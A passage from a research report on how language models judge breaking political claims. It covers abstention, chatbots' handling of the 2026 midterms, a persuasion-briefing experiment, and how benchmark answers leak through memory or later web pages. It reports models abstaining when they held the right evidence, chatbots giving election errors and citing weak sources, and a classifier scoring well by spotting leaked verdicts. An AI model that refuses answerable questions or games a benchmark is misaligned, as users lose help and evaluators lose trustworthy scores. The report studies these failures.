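A simpler rule uses dates instead of confidence. The model abstains if the event is later than its cutoff and a search has found nothing relevant. This rule would have prevented most of GPT-OSS-120B's errors. It would also block some verdicts that general knowledge can justify, such as rejecting the claim that Barron Trump, who is too young to be a senator, had announced a Senate run.

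### How models used "not enough information"

DeVerna and colleagues gave models summaries of PolitiFact articles and told them to answer "not enough information" if the summaries weren't relevant to the claim. To score these abstentions, the researchers assumed that a model had enough information if the summaries included one of PolitiFact's article on that claim, and that it should otherwise abstain.

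Models had the right summary for 97% of the claims and gave a verdict on about 90%, so most of their decisions to answer or abstain were correct. But the abstentions had low precision and recall, because models often abstained when they had the right summary and often gave a verdict when they didn't.

If models abstained on about 10% of claims and the summary was missing for 3%, at most three in ten abstentions could count as correct. DeepSeek-V3's results suggest this excess caution did little harm. Given six summaries, the model matched PolitiFact's grade on 85% of all claims, and its precision averaged 0.97 across the grades, so most of the other 15% were probably abstentions rather than wrong grades.

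The low recall is harder to interpret because a model without the right summary may still have remembered the claim or found the answer in a summary about a similar claim. Some of the verdicts counted as failures to abstain may therefore have been justified. Models also abstained nearly twice as often on "Pants on Fire" claims, for which the retrieval system missed the right summary more often. This suggests they responded to missing evidence at least some of the time.

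DeVerna and colleagues report these figures only for tests with summaries, so the figures don't show how often models abstained when they relied on memory or web search alone. The failure to abstain affected at most 3% of the claims in this experiment, but it could affect every breaking claim, because the right summary is always missing for those claims.

### Election results in 2024 and 2026

A company can also decide in advance to withhold answers on a whole subject. OpenAI (2024) announced that, from election day on 5 November, people who asked ChatGPT about the results would see a message encouraging them to check the Associated Press, Reuters or their election board. ChatGPT received about two million such queries on that day and the next, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT election query redirects highlight concerns over AI's factual reliability*. In the month before election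 day, it had responded to about a million questions about how to vote by referring people to the official site CanIVote.org.

Redirection doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so it works even if the model doesn't detect what it has missed. But users must look elsewhere even after the result is clear.

By the November 2026 midterms, companies were more willing to let their chatbots answer. Prem and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI Election Policy*, compared the companies' rules. Google, which had generally restricted Gemini's election answers in 2024, now planned to supply live results from the Associated Press and direct Gemini to Google Search. Anthropic's approach was to trigger a web search and point users to authoritative sources. Meta and Microsoft had published no election policy for their chatbots, nor had xAI for Grok.

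OpenAI had announced in May that ChatGPT would provide live vote counts from the Associated Press, according to Axios' *OpenAI readies cyber, misinformation defenses ahead of elections* (2026). ChatGPT would also follow the agency's calls on who had won, according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI launches election war room* (2026). These sources describe the companies' plans and don't test the answers users received on election night.

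A live results service is a form of curated retrieval that also covers unsettled claims. If the Associated Press hasn't called a race, the chatbot can cite the agency instead of estimating its own confidence. This works because elections are held on a known date and the agency counts votes and calls winners across the country. Nobody can do the same for a new accusation against a candidate.

The chatbot must also use the service. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* reports a test with more than 600 prompts about the midterms, in which Claude Opus 4.7 triggered a web search 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95%. All three example prompts include the year 2026, so the rate could be lower for questions without a time cue.

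Answering instead of redirecting also exposes users to more errors. In data from October 2026, Innovating for the Public Good found that 13.9% of chatbots' answers about voting procedures were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, NPR reported. Claude gave wrong or outdated information in a third of its answers, including one that listed Michigan registration deadlines later than the real ones. Anthropic objected that some safeguards may not have been active because part of the study used the API, but the researchers said a separate comparison with the web interface found similar results.

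Some improvements may have come too late for that study. In a 20 October update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI announced that voting information from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan organisation, was now available in ChatGPT throughout the United States.

These arrangements can change quickly. *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (CITP Blog, 2026) reports on a Princeton study in which 167 users in five states questioned ChatGPT from 11 to 14 November. ChatGPT had cited Democracy Works in 78% of its answers to requests for voting advice before the election, but cited it in none afterwards. It also named a better match for the user's priorities in 34 of 616 answers, up from 2 of 576 before the election.

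The change shows that how readily a chatbot answers can shift within weeks, although advice on whom to vote for isn't a factual verdict. OpenAI may have switched off a safeguard after the election. The researchers had also reworded the questions to ask whom the user should have voted for, and the past tense may have made ChatGPT more likely to answer. Their results are preliminary.

### Judging a claim by how it persuades

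*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, by Tong Guo and three colleagues, tests whether knowing common persuasion strategies can help a judge that lacks the facts. GPT-4o listed up to five tactics for each of the ClaimReview claims, and two researchers sorted the results into 48 strategies, most of which fell into 13 groups. About 65% of the claims appealed to authority, a similar share to emotion and 30% to fear. Conspiracy theories, fabricated information and appeals to fear occurred together more often than chance would predict.

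These percentages come from a collection with very few true claims, so they don't establish that the strategies are more common in falsehoods than in accurate news, as they must be to count as evidence of falsehood. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and that 30% of false claims but only 10% of true ones appeal to fear. If the claim appeals to fear, the probability that it is false is 30/(30 + 10) = 75%, still too low for a verdict at *c* = 4. If true claims appeal to fear just as often as false ones, the probability stays at 50%.

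For the experiment, the researchers needed claims that GPT-4o mini couldn't judge from memory. They first asked the model about 20 events: what year each took place, whether it had reliable knowledge of it and which facts it could recall. It reported no reliable knowledge of eight. GPT-4o then wrote 800 false claims about those eight, and GPT-4o mini judged each claim and named its basis for doing so:

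| Stated basis | Claims out of 800 | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| No reliable basis | 398 | 2.31 |
| General knowledge of the topic | 370 | 4.36 |
| Resemblance to a known conspiracy theory | 31 | – |
| Specific facts from training | 1 | – |

The lower confidence on claims without a basis is promising, because software could use it to decide when to withhold a verdict. But the model reported both the basis and the confidence, so neither can confirm the other. The researchers also ran this test only on false claims, so it doesn't show whether the model would be equally cautious about rejecting true ones.

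The main experiment used 240 of the false claims and 40 true ones about the same events, which the researchers took from news outlets and official sources. GPT-4o mini rated how believable each claim was, from 1 to 7, while playing the part of 50 American adults based on real survey respondents. It did so under five conditions:

- No briefing: the model received only the task.
- Accuracy prompt: the model had to consider whether the claim was accurate to the best of its knowledge.
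- Reminder: the prompt explained that a persuasion strategy shows how somebody communicates a claim, not whether it is true.
- Strategies: the model read about the 13 groups, how common they are and which occur together, then named those in the claim before rating it.
- Strategies and reminder: the model received both texts.

The researchers repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows the gap between the average ratings of true and false claims. The "no basis" columns include only the false claims for which that model had reported no reliable basis.

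| Briefing | GPT-4o mini, all claims | GPT-4o mini, no basis | Gemini 2.5 Flash, no basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy prompt | 0.77 | 0.24 | 1.16 |
| Reminder | 1.00 | 0.41 | 1.29 |
| Strategies | 1.61 | 1.30 | 0.44 |
| Strategies and reminder | 2.06 | 1.66 | 1.96 |

The full briefing improved GPT-4o mini's ratings of both true and false claims. Its average rating of true claims rose from 4.03 to 4.69, and its average rating of false ones fell from 3.25 to 2.63. The chance that it rated a random true claim above a random false one, counting ties as half, rose from 68% to 81%.

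Gemini did worse when it was taught the strategies without the reminder. Its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its rating of false ones stayed at 4.38. A developer who only teaches a model to spot manipulation may therefore make it rate true claims lower without making it better at rejecting false ones.

Besides distinguishing style from truth, the reminder told the model to assess each claim's plausibility and be sceptical only of claims that were "both strategy-laden AND factually implausible". A model judges plausibility from what it learned in training, so a dramatic report of Maduro's capture could have met both conditions. Some of the 40 true claims were also startling, such as Sheikh Hasina's flight from Bangladesh after 15 years as prime minister, but the published averages don't show how the briefing affected judgments of these claims.

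### The same briefing for people

In July 2026, 749 American adults rated 20 claims each after receiving one of the five briefings. The gap between their ratings of true and false claims was 2.05 points without a briefing and 2.28 with the full one. The difference of 0.23 was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.58). On topics that participants called unfamiliar, the full briefing widened the gap by 0.42 points, compared with 0.04 on familiar topics.

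Average belief in true claims was almost identical in all five groups, so the briefing did not appear to make people more cynical overall. The result for unfamiliar topics is less certain, because participants rated their familiarity after the briefing. More people also dropped out of the two groups that had to study the strategies (15%, compared with 8% in the others), so those who remained may have been more motivated.

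Without any briefing, people separated true from false claims about as well as GPT-4o mini did with the full briefing. But people had an advantage because many of the events were about two years old by then and had been widely covered. The experiment therefore shows little about how people would judge a claim in its first hours.

### Would it work on real news?

The false claims may have been unusually easy to recognise from their style. GPT-4o wrote 192 of the 240 with guidance on persuasion strategies from the same research, and the full briefing taught the judge to look for those strategies. The other 48 came from a prompt without such guidance. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested the briefing on falsehoods written by people.

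The true claims were also few, and some read like encyclopedia entries, such as the claim that the opening parade at the Paris Olympics was about 6 kilometres long. The researchers didn't test whether GPT-4o mini had already learned these claims in training. Some concern facts from before its October 2023 cutoff, such as the 2022 founding of Project 2025, a conservative plan for the next Republican administration. The model may have relied on its training data to judge those.

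The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o mini's best result is only 2.03 to 2.09, but it reflects variation among the 50 simulated people, not among claims or events. Because the result is based on just 40 true claims about eight events, a new set of claims could produce a result well outside this range.

In a separate test with 2,000 false claims, the researchers studied an attacker who uses the same knowledge. When the judge had no briefing, giving GPT-4o guidance on strategies raised the average believability of its claims from 2.68 to as much as 2.94. The full briefing lowered believability by 0.60 points on average, which is more than the attacker gained. But this test contained no true claims, so it can't show whether the judge became more accurate or just more doubtful. The researchers also didn't try telling GPT-4o to write in the plain style of a news agency, which would be an obvious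 way to evade a judge that looks for persuasion.

True reports can also use the strategies that the briefing describes. The man in the fabricated video about James Talarico claimed the authority of a victim and appealed to viewers' emotions, but a real victim would probably do the same. A fact-checking service could use such cues to decide which claims its staff should investigate first, but it would still need evidence, such as the real former student's denial, to call the accusation false.

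## Measuring accuracy on claims newer than the model

Researchers mostly test fact-checking models on old claims, because they need reference verdicts to score the answers. But on an old claim, a model can draw on information that nobody had when the claim appeared. Lu and Setiawan distinguish two such leaks. The model may have memorised the outcome in training, or it may retrieve a page written after the claim. Both leaks can raise the score, but neither helps with a claim that is an hour old.

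Answers can leak through the model's memory or through web search, and each leak needs its own remedy. If researchers use only claims newer than the model's training data, the model can't have memorised the outcomes. But if they test an October claim in November, a web search can still return anything written in between, including fact-checks. Restricting the search to pages published before the claim keeps the fact-checks out, but the model may still remember the outcome of an older claim. Hiding the names in old claims sharply lowered recall on true ones, which suggests that such memories affect the scores.

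### Evidence taken from the fact-check

The most direct leak is a page that contains the fact-checkers' verdict. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, measured how common such pages are in MultiFC, a large collection of claims from 26 fact-checking organisations with Google search results as evidence. For 16,244 claims that fact-checkers had rated as misinformation, they used software to find evidence that came from a fact-checking site or contained a telltale phrase about the claim's truth. The software found leaked evidence for 69.7% of the claims.

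Blocking fact-checking sites would not have solved the problem, because other websites repeat their verdicts. One claim was that the country singer Merle Haggard had left his estate to an LGBT group. The evidence included a Pinterest page that attributed the story to "fake news reports".

The true share of claims with leaked evidence was probably higher. Glockner and colleagues checked 100 of the flagged claims by hand and confirmed a leak in 97. They also checked 100 claims that the software had not flagged and found leaks in 32. Combining the two samples gives

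0.697 × 0.97 + 0.303 × 0.32 = 0.77,

or about 77% of the claims.

To see whether models exploit this, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict PolitiFact's ratings. It was right 59% of the time on claims with leaked evidence and 26% of the time on claims without it. When they trained it on the evidence alone, without the claim, its accuracy on claims with leaked evidence was still 59%. The model had learned to recognise verdicts in the search results, which is also the easiest way to score well in the PolitiFact experiment by DeVerna and colleagues.

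Removing the leaked pages often leaves nothing that refutes the claim. Of the 100 unflagged claims, 68 had no leaked evidence, and only five of those 68 had a page that contradicted any part of the claim.

Before fact-checkers looked into the claim that half a million sharks could be killed to make COVID-19 vaccines, nobody had a reason to publish an article saying that vaccine production would not kill sharks. The fact-checkers refuted the claim by tracing it to a false assumption that the vaccines contained squalene, a substance harvested from sharks. Glockner and colleagues studied how PolitiFact and Snopes had refuted 75 false claims. In 49 cases, the fact-checkers had to trace the claim to its basis and show that the basis was wrong or untrustworthy. They found evidence that contradicted the claim by itself, such as official statistics, in only 20 cases.

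A system that only compares a claim's wording with other pages might therefore be able to refute about a quarter of such claims before a fact-check exists. Newer systems that search in rounds can also look for a claim's source, so their limit is probably higher. Lu and Setiawan consider measuring this limit more important than improving any single system.

### Earlier and later evidence compared

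Lu and Setiawan used AVeriTeC, a dataset whose developers had tried to keep out leaked evidence, to measure the effect of pages published after a claim. Each claim comes with short answers taken from web pages. The researchers removed answers that came from fact-checking sites and tried to date the remaining pages. They then gave Qwen3-14B the claim and up to five of the most relevant answers, once using only those dated on or before the day of the claim and once using all of them.

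| Claims | Number | Accuracy, earlier evidence only | Accuracy, later evidence allowed | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No datable earlier evidence | 1,361 | 74.6% | 83.5% | 9.0 |
| Some datable earlier evidence | 1,152 | 82.4% | 85.5% | 3.1 |
| All | 2,513 | 78.2% | 84.4% | 6.3 |

The overall gain is the average of the other two, weighted by the number of claims:

(1,361 × 9.0 + 1,152 × 3.1) / 2,513 = 6.3.

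For the 1,361 claims, the model had no evidence in the stricter condition, so the 9.0-point difference measures the effect of having evidence of any date rather than none. For the other 1,152, it had evidence in both conditions, so the 3.1-point difference is a better estimate of the gain from hindsight. Over all the claims, later evidence raised recall on true claims by 10.4 points, more than it raised accuracy.

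Where earlier evidence existed, it seems to have improved accuracy more than later evidence did. Without evidence, the model judged 75.3% of all the claims correctly, which implies an accuracy of about 76% on the 1,152 claims if it handled an empty evidence list in the same way. On that estimate, earlier evidence added about six points and later evidence another three.

Even the 3.1 points may be too high, because the researchers could not date most of the pages. They found a publication date for 40% of the 5,565 answers, in the web address or the page's code. For another 40% they had only the date an archive copied the page, and for 19% they had no date. A copy made before the claim proves that the page already existed, but a page copied later may also be older than the claim. Lu and Setiawan left out all the doubtful pages.

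As a result, their filter removed 68% of the evidence that the model would otherwise have read, although only 19% of the pages with a publication date were newer than the claim. Many of the discarded pages were probably already online when the claim appeared, so a fact-checker could have read them that day. The filter may also have let in newer information, since a page can be updated after its publication date. The researchers did not check a sample of the dates by hand.

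### No effect on a second benchmark

In the same experiment on QuanTemp++, a collection of claims involving numbers and dates, later evidence changed accuracy on 5,537 claims by only 0.05 points. The two conditions were almost identical because 91% of the evidence passed the date filter and 70% of the claims had the same five pieces of evidence both times. The benefit of later pages therefore depends heavily on how a benchmark's developers collected its evidence.

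To build QuanTemp++, V, Prabhu and Anand (2025) blocked more than 150 fact-checking sites and limited searches to pages from before the claim (*A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition*). But a language model wrote the search queries after reading the published fact-check.

One example in its instructions is a claim that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, had broken election rules by holding a rally in Howrah on 6 April 2021. The fact-check found that he hadn't, because the area voted on 10 April and the ban on campaigning covers only the last 48 hours. The example queries include where Howrah votes and how the "silence period" affects campaigning. A system judging the claim on the day of the rally would have had to come up with those queries itself. So a page can be older than the claim and still be in the collection only because of hindsight.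 V and colleagues recognise that such queries can't be used on new claims, and they trained a smaller model to write queries from the claim alone, but the evidence in the collection still comes from the original queries.

A system can also fail to benefit from later evidence because it ignores evidence in general. Lu and Setiawan trained a small classifier on Qwen3-14B's internal representation of each claim and its evidence. Allowing later evidence hardly changed the classifier's accuracy on AVeriTeC. They then cut the representation it could use from 32 numbers per claim to two, to make it rely less on memorised outcomes. With this restriction, later evidence raised recall on true claims by 5.4 points, compared with 1.5 before, though the results varied a lot between training runs. Reducing the leak from memorised outcomes may therefore expose the leak from later evidence.

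The restriction did not fully prevent memorisation. Even with a single number per claim, the representation still contained some information about the outcome, and macro F1 had fallen from 0.61 with eight numbers to 0.51. Testing on newer claims is more dependable.

### Search engines' date filters

QuanTemp++ relied on a search engine to exclude later pages, as many other experiments do. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested whether such filtering works in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They took 393 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose answers were now known. For each question, they collected about 100 pages from Google, using its "before:" filter to exclude everything after the day the question opened. They did the same with DuckDuckGo's date filter. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, then rated how much each page revealed about the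 answer.

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 393 | 389 |
| Pages | 38,879 | 34,454 |
| Pages with information from after the cutoff | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page that revealed a lot | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The ratings are reasonably reliable. On 134 pages, the model gave the same rating as human annotators 76% of the time, and most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings.

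Later information got through in four ways:

- Updated pages: a database of missile tests first published in 2017 included launches up to 2023.
- Links to newer articles: a 2016 article about North Korea had a "related articles" section that mentioned a missile launch in December 2023, which answered the question.
- Wrong dates: a page that gave 2020 as its last update stated that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
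- Missing events: a CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, so a model could infer that none had broken out by 2024.

To measure the effect on scores, El Lahib and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b forecast the answers to 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after its training data ended. Lower Brier scores are better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. The model averaged 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with pages that contained no later information, and 0.108 with pages that revealed a lot about the answer. The researchers chose questions for which Google had returned at least one page with the answer, so the average effect over all questions would be smaller.

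The 41% also comes from a large set of pages, and most systems open only a few. In the forecasting test, an average of 2.6 pages per question contained the answer. A system that opened five of 100 pages at random would have a 12% chance (1 − 0.974⁵) of seeing one of them. The real risk is probably higher, since pages that contain the answer are likely to rank well and look relevant. The problem was less severe for recent questions. On Google, 46% of the pages for 2021 questions contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025 questions, whose pages had had less time to change.

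These results cast doubt on some of the date controls in fact-checking research. ClaimCheck's filter apparently let through a press release that was two years too new. OpenFC's software rejects pages with a later date or no date, but it could still accept a misdated page like the one about NATO. The lack of an effect on QuanTemp++ is also less reassuring than it looks, because the pages that passed as earlier evidence may contain later information too. Both conditions would then have the same leak, so comparing them could not reveal it.

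### Questions written from fresh news

Researchers can prevent memorised answers by writing questions about events that happened after training. *LIVENEWSBENCH* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) automates this. Its software takes major events from Wikipedia's current events pages and collects articles about each from around 100 reputable news outlets. GPT-5.1 then writes a question that requires information from several articles and has a short answer that won't change. The software keeps the question only if GPT-5.1 gives the same answer after rereading the articles. One of the researchers checked the results, rejecting about 15%, until 200 questions about events of November and December 2025 had passed.

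The models could make up to five searches and open up to five pages. The researchers also ran the test without internet access:

| Model | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10.0% | 84.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.0% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.5% | 49.5% |
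| Kimi K2 Thinking | 14.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.0% | 27.0% |

The low scores without search suggest that the models had memorised few of the answers. By contrast, GPT-5.2 scored 72.2% without search on FreshQA, an older benchmark that keeps its questions and updates only the answers. Models can still guess some answers about new events. Several correctly named the CIA when asked which American agency had struck a dock in Venezuela, probably because of the CIA's history of covert operations. Any test on new events should therefore include a run without search to measure how much a model gets right by guessing.

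The scores with search partly measure how well a model works with particular software. Kimi K2 Thinking used the wrong format for its searches or page visits on 44% of the questions. Compared with their scores using the researchers' software, GPT-5.2 did better with OpenAI's own search service, at 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did less than half as well with Anthropic's, at 40%. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why, because the companies disclose little about how their services work.

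The test's main drawback for political claims is that every question has a settled answer. A model never has to reject a false claim or recognise that nobody knows yet. The searches also took place after the events and could return pages of any date, so the test covers post-cutoff information but not breaking news. Zhang and colleagues plan a version with answers that change as events unfold, which would be closer to breaking news.

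The questions also become outdated quickly. The training data of GPT-6 Astra runs to April 2026, so a test on events from late 2025 no longer shows how the model handles events after its training data ends. Zhang and colleagues have promised new questions every quarter, and a set costs only about $700 to produce. VeriTaS also has new claims every quarter, but they come with fact-checks that researchers still have to keep out of the search results.

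### Frozen copies of the web

Researchers can keep fact-checks out of the search results by saving the relevant pages before anyone knows the answer and letting the model search only the saved copies. El Lahib and colleagues recommend this but haven't tested how well it works. A saved page can't gain new paragraphs or links to newer articles, and researchers don't have to trust the date printed on it.

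The search engine can still introduce hindsight. El Lahib and colleagues describe a 2025 benchmark by the company FutureSearch in which Google ranks the pages and the software returns only those it saved while the question was open. Google's ranking reflects what seems relevant today, so a page that turned out to be right may rank higher than it did then. A completely frozen test would need its own search engine or a saved copy of the original rankings.

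Frozen pages also limit what a good system can find. If a model runs a query that the researchers didn't anticipate, the page it needs may be missing, and a sensible search will look like a failure. For a breaking claim, researchers would have to start saving pages within minutes, including social media posts that users may soon delete.

Testing the system while the claim is still new avoids this problem. Researchers save the answer immediately and score it once the facts are known, as Full Fact did with claims it was about to fact-check. Pages published later can't affect the answer, but researchers can repeat the test with another model a month later only if someone also saved the earlier pages.

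### Audits during the 2026 midterms

Several organisations tested chatbots before the American midterm elections. States United's *AI and Elections* notes that registration deadlines, polling places and candidates differ between states and local areas and change with each election. This makes voting rules a hard subject for models.

The consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots for Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), using real voters' questions about candidates, polls and voting rules. States United, a nonprofit, collected nearly 1,000 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI in six swing states, according to CyberScoop. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London research organisation, put 2,400 prompts to six models for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). Forum AI published two studies. Its *Introducing NewsBench* describes the first, from May, in which four chatbots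 answered 3,136 prompts about news and politics. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) gives that study's error rate for elections. The day before the vote, AFP reported the second study, which covered eight models.

| Audit | Questions | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFPG, October 2026 | All voter questions | Clear factual error | 5.1% |
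| IFPG, October 2026 | All voter questions | Clear error or misleading claim | 10.9% |
| IFPG, October 2026 | How to vote | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
| States United, 2025 | Elections, six states | Verifiable factual error | 6.9% (Google), 8.2% (ChatGPT) |
| States United, 2026 | Elections, three states | Verifiable factual error | 0% |
| ISD, 2026 | General prompts in English | Incomplete or inaccurate | 29% |
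| Forum AI, May 2026 | Elections | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Forum AI, autumn 2026 | Elections | At least one factual error | Almost 40% |

Failure rates vary partly because the definitions of failure differ. IFPG's rate doubles when it includes misleading claims, and ISD also counts answers that leave something out.

Length may matter as much, because an answer with more facts has more chances to contain an error. If a chatbot gets each fact right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, an answer with five facts has about a 10% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.98⁵), and an answer with 25 facts has about a 40% chance. Two audits could therefore report very different error rates for chatbots that are equally accurate on each fact, if one audit tested requests for a date and the other tested requests for an overview of a campaign.

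The choice of chatbots explains less. Forum AI's May study included Grok, which IFPG didn't test. Grok made errors in nearly 52% of its election answers, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). But the other three chatbots still had an average error rate of about 31%, assuming all four gave the same number of answers.

The method of scoring could add to the gap. In May, Forum AI used AI judges that agreed with a consensus of human experts 86% of the time. Suppose that they misjudged 14% of correct answers and 14% of wrong ones. The measured error rate would then be

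measured rate = 0.86 × true rate + 0.14 × (1 − true rate).

Over all subjects, Forum AI measured an error rate of about 30%, which would correspond to a true rate of 22%. The 22% is only an illustration, because the 86% may not apply to factual errors and the judges may have missed more errors than they invented. Press coverage gives even less detail about the autumn study. The news site Infobae noted that AFP did not report how many questions Forum AI had asked or how it had scored the answers.

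States United's finding of zero errors is encouraging, but the strength of that evidence depends on the number of answers tested. With no errors in *n* answers, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence level, or about 3% for 100 answers.

### Differences between chatbots and interfaces

An average over several chatbots can hide large differences. NPR reports that Claude and Copilot made three-quarters of the clear errors in IFPG's study. If all seven chatbots gave the same number of answers, the average error rate was about 13% for those two and about 2% for the other five. On questions about how to vote, Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. In Forum AI's May study, about 9% of all ChatGPT's answers had errors, compared with 41% of Claude's.

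Anthropic's objection that IFPG had partly tested Claude through the API should be taken seriously, because Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on LiveNewsBench differed by 42 points between two ways of searching. IFPG was right to run a comparison with the web interface, but that study was internal, so outsiders can't easily assess it.

A test of ChatGPT run through the API, or in early October, might not have included the Democracy Works voting information that OpenAI had added by 20 October. An audit therefore has to record the date and interface as well as the model's name.

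### What the chatbots cited

In Forum AI's May study, about 15% of all answers cited at least one state-controlled foreign outlet. Among answers on foreign policy, the share was 35% overall, 51% for ChatGPT and 44% for Grok. Some of these citations had no obvious purpose. For instance, Claude cited the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when asked what form of government the United States has. More than 45% of all answers cited a commercial source, such as a shop or an investment bank. When asked about liberals' views on gun regulation, Claude and Grok both cited Ammo.com, which sells firearms supplies.

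Claude had the best average score for source quality but still made a factual error in about four of ten answers. In one, it found the right NPR article but attributed two quotations from Adelita Grijalva to Representative Raúl Grijalva, who had died months earlier.

IFPG found that chatbots generally cited less trustworthy websites when voters asked about an opponent's accusations against a candidate. When voters asked who was winning a race, all seven chatbots commonly cited betting markets such as Polymarket. Betting odds are poor evidence for a claim about a result because they can change quickly and don't establish who has won.

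### From voters' questions to verdicts

Most of these audits asked for facts that were available on official websites. Forum AI found that Gemini 3.6 Flash gave 3 November as the deadline for requesting a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, a week after the actual deadline. The correct date was public, so the error came from how the system searched or read. The audits therefore measure how well chatbots find current facts, but provide little information about how they judge a claim while the evidence is incomplete.

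In Forum AI's May study, chatbots made errors in 44% of answers about breaking news and 26% of answers on subjects that change little, according to Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*. The difference may have causes other than recency, such as more numbers and quotations in the answers about breaking news. Research by the Brennan Center for Justice, which AFP also reported, found that leading chatbots resisted common conspiracy theories about elections, such as rigged voting machines, even when users kept insisting. Those theories are old enough for many rebuttals to have appeared in the models' training data.

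The election results would make a better test of verdicts. For each race, researchers could write one claim that the Democrat had won and one that the Republican had. Half of the claims would eventually be true, which is rare in collections of fact-checks. They could ask a chatbot to judge each claim every hour from the close of voting. Until the Associated Press called the race, the justified verdict would usually be "not enough information", and after that it would be true or false. For the Senate race in Alaska, this would have shown whether a chatbot waited for the result or relied on the early lead. Judging these claims would still be easier than judging a new accusation.

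### What a sound test would record

A sound test of breaking claims would let somebody else reconstruct what the model could have known and what it did with that information. For each claim, the researchers would record:

- the exact wording, the speaker, and when the claim appeared
- the model's version and cutoff, with its verdict from memory alone
- when and how they asked: the app or the API, the instructions, and whether search was on
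- the queries, the order of the results, and a copy of each page as the model received it
- when the first fact-check or official result appeared
- two reference verdicts, one based on the evidence available when the model answered and one on what people learned later
- the verdicts from several identical runs, including every abstention.

They would report recall separately for true and false claims, which requires enough of each. With *n* true claims, the margin of error for a recall near 50% is about

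1.96 × √(0.25/*n*).

A margin of error of ten percentage points requires 96 true claims, and a margin of five requires 385. Glockner and colleagues report that fewer than 10% of the claims PolitiFact chose to check in 2021 were correct. At that rate, researchers would need about 1,000 fact-checked claims for the wider margin and almost 4,000 for the narrower one. It would be quicker to collect true claims from elsewhere, such as early news reports that later proved accurate, and record them in the same way before anyone knew they were true.
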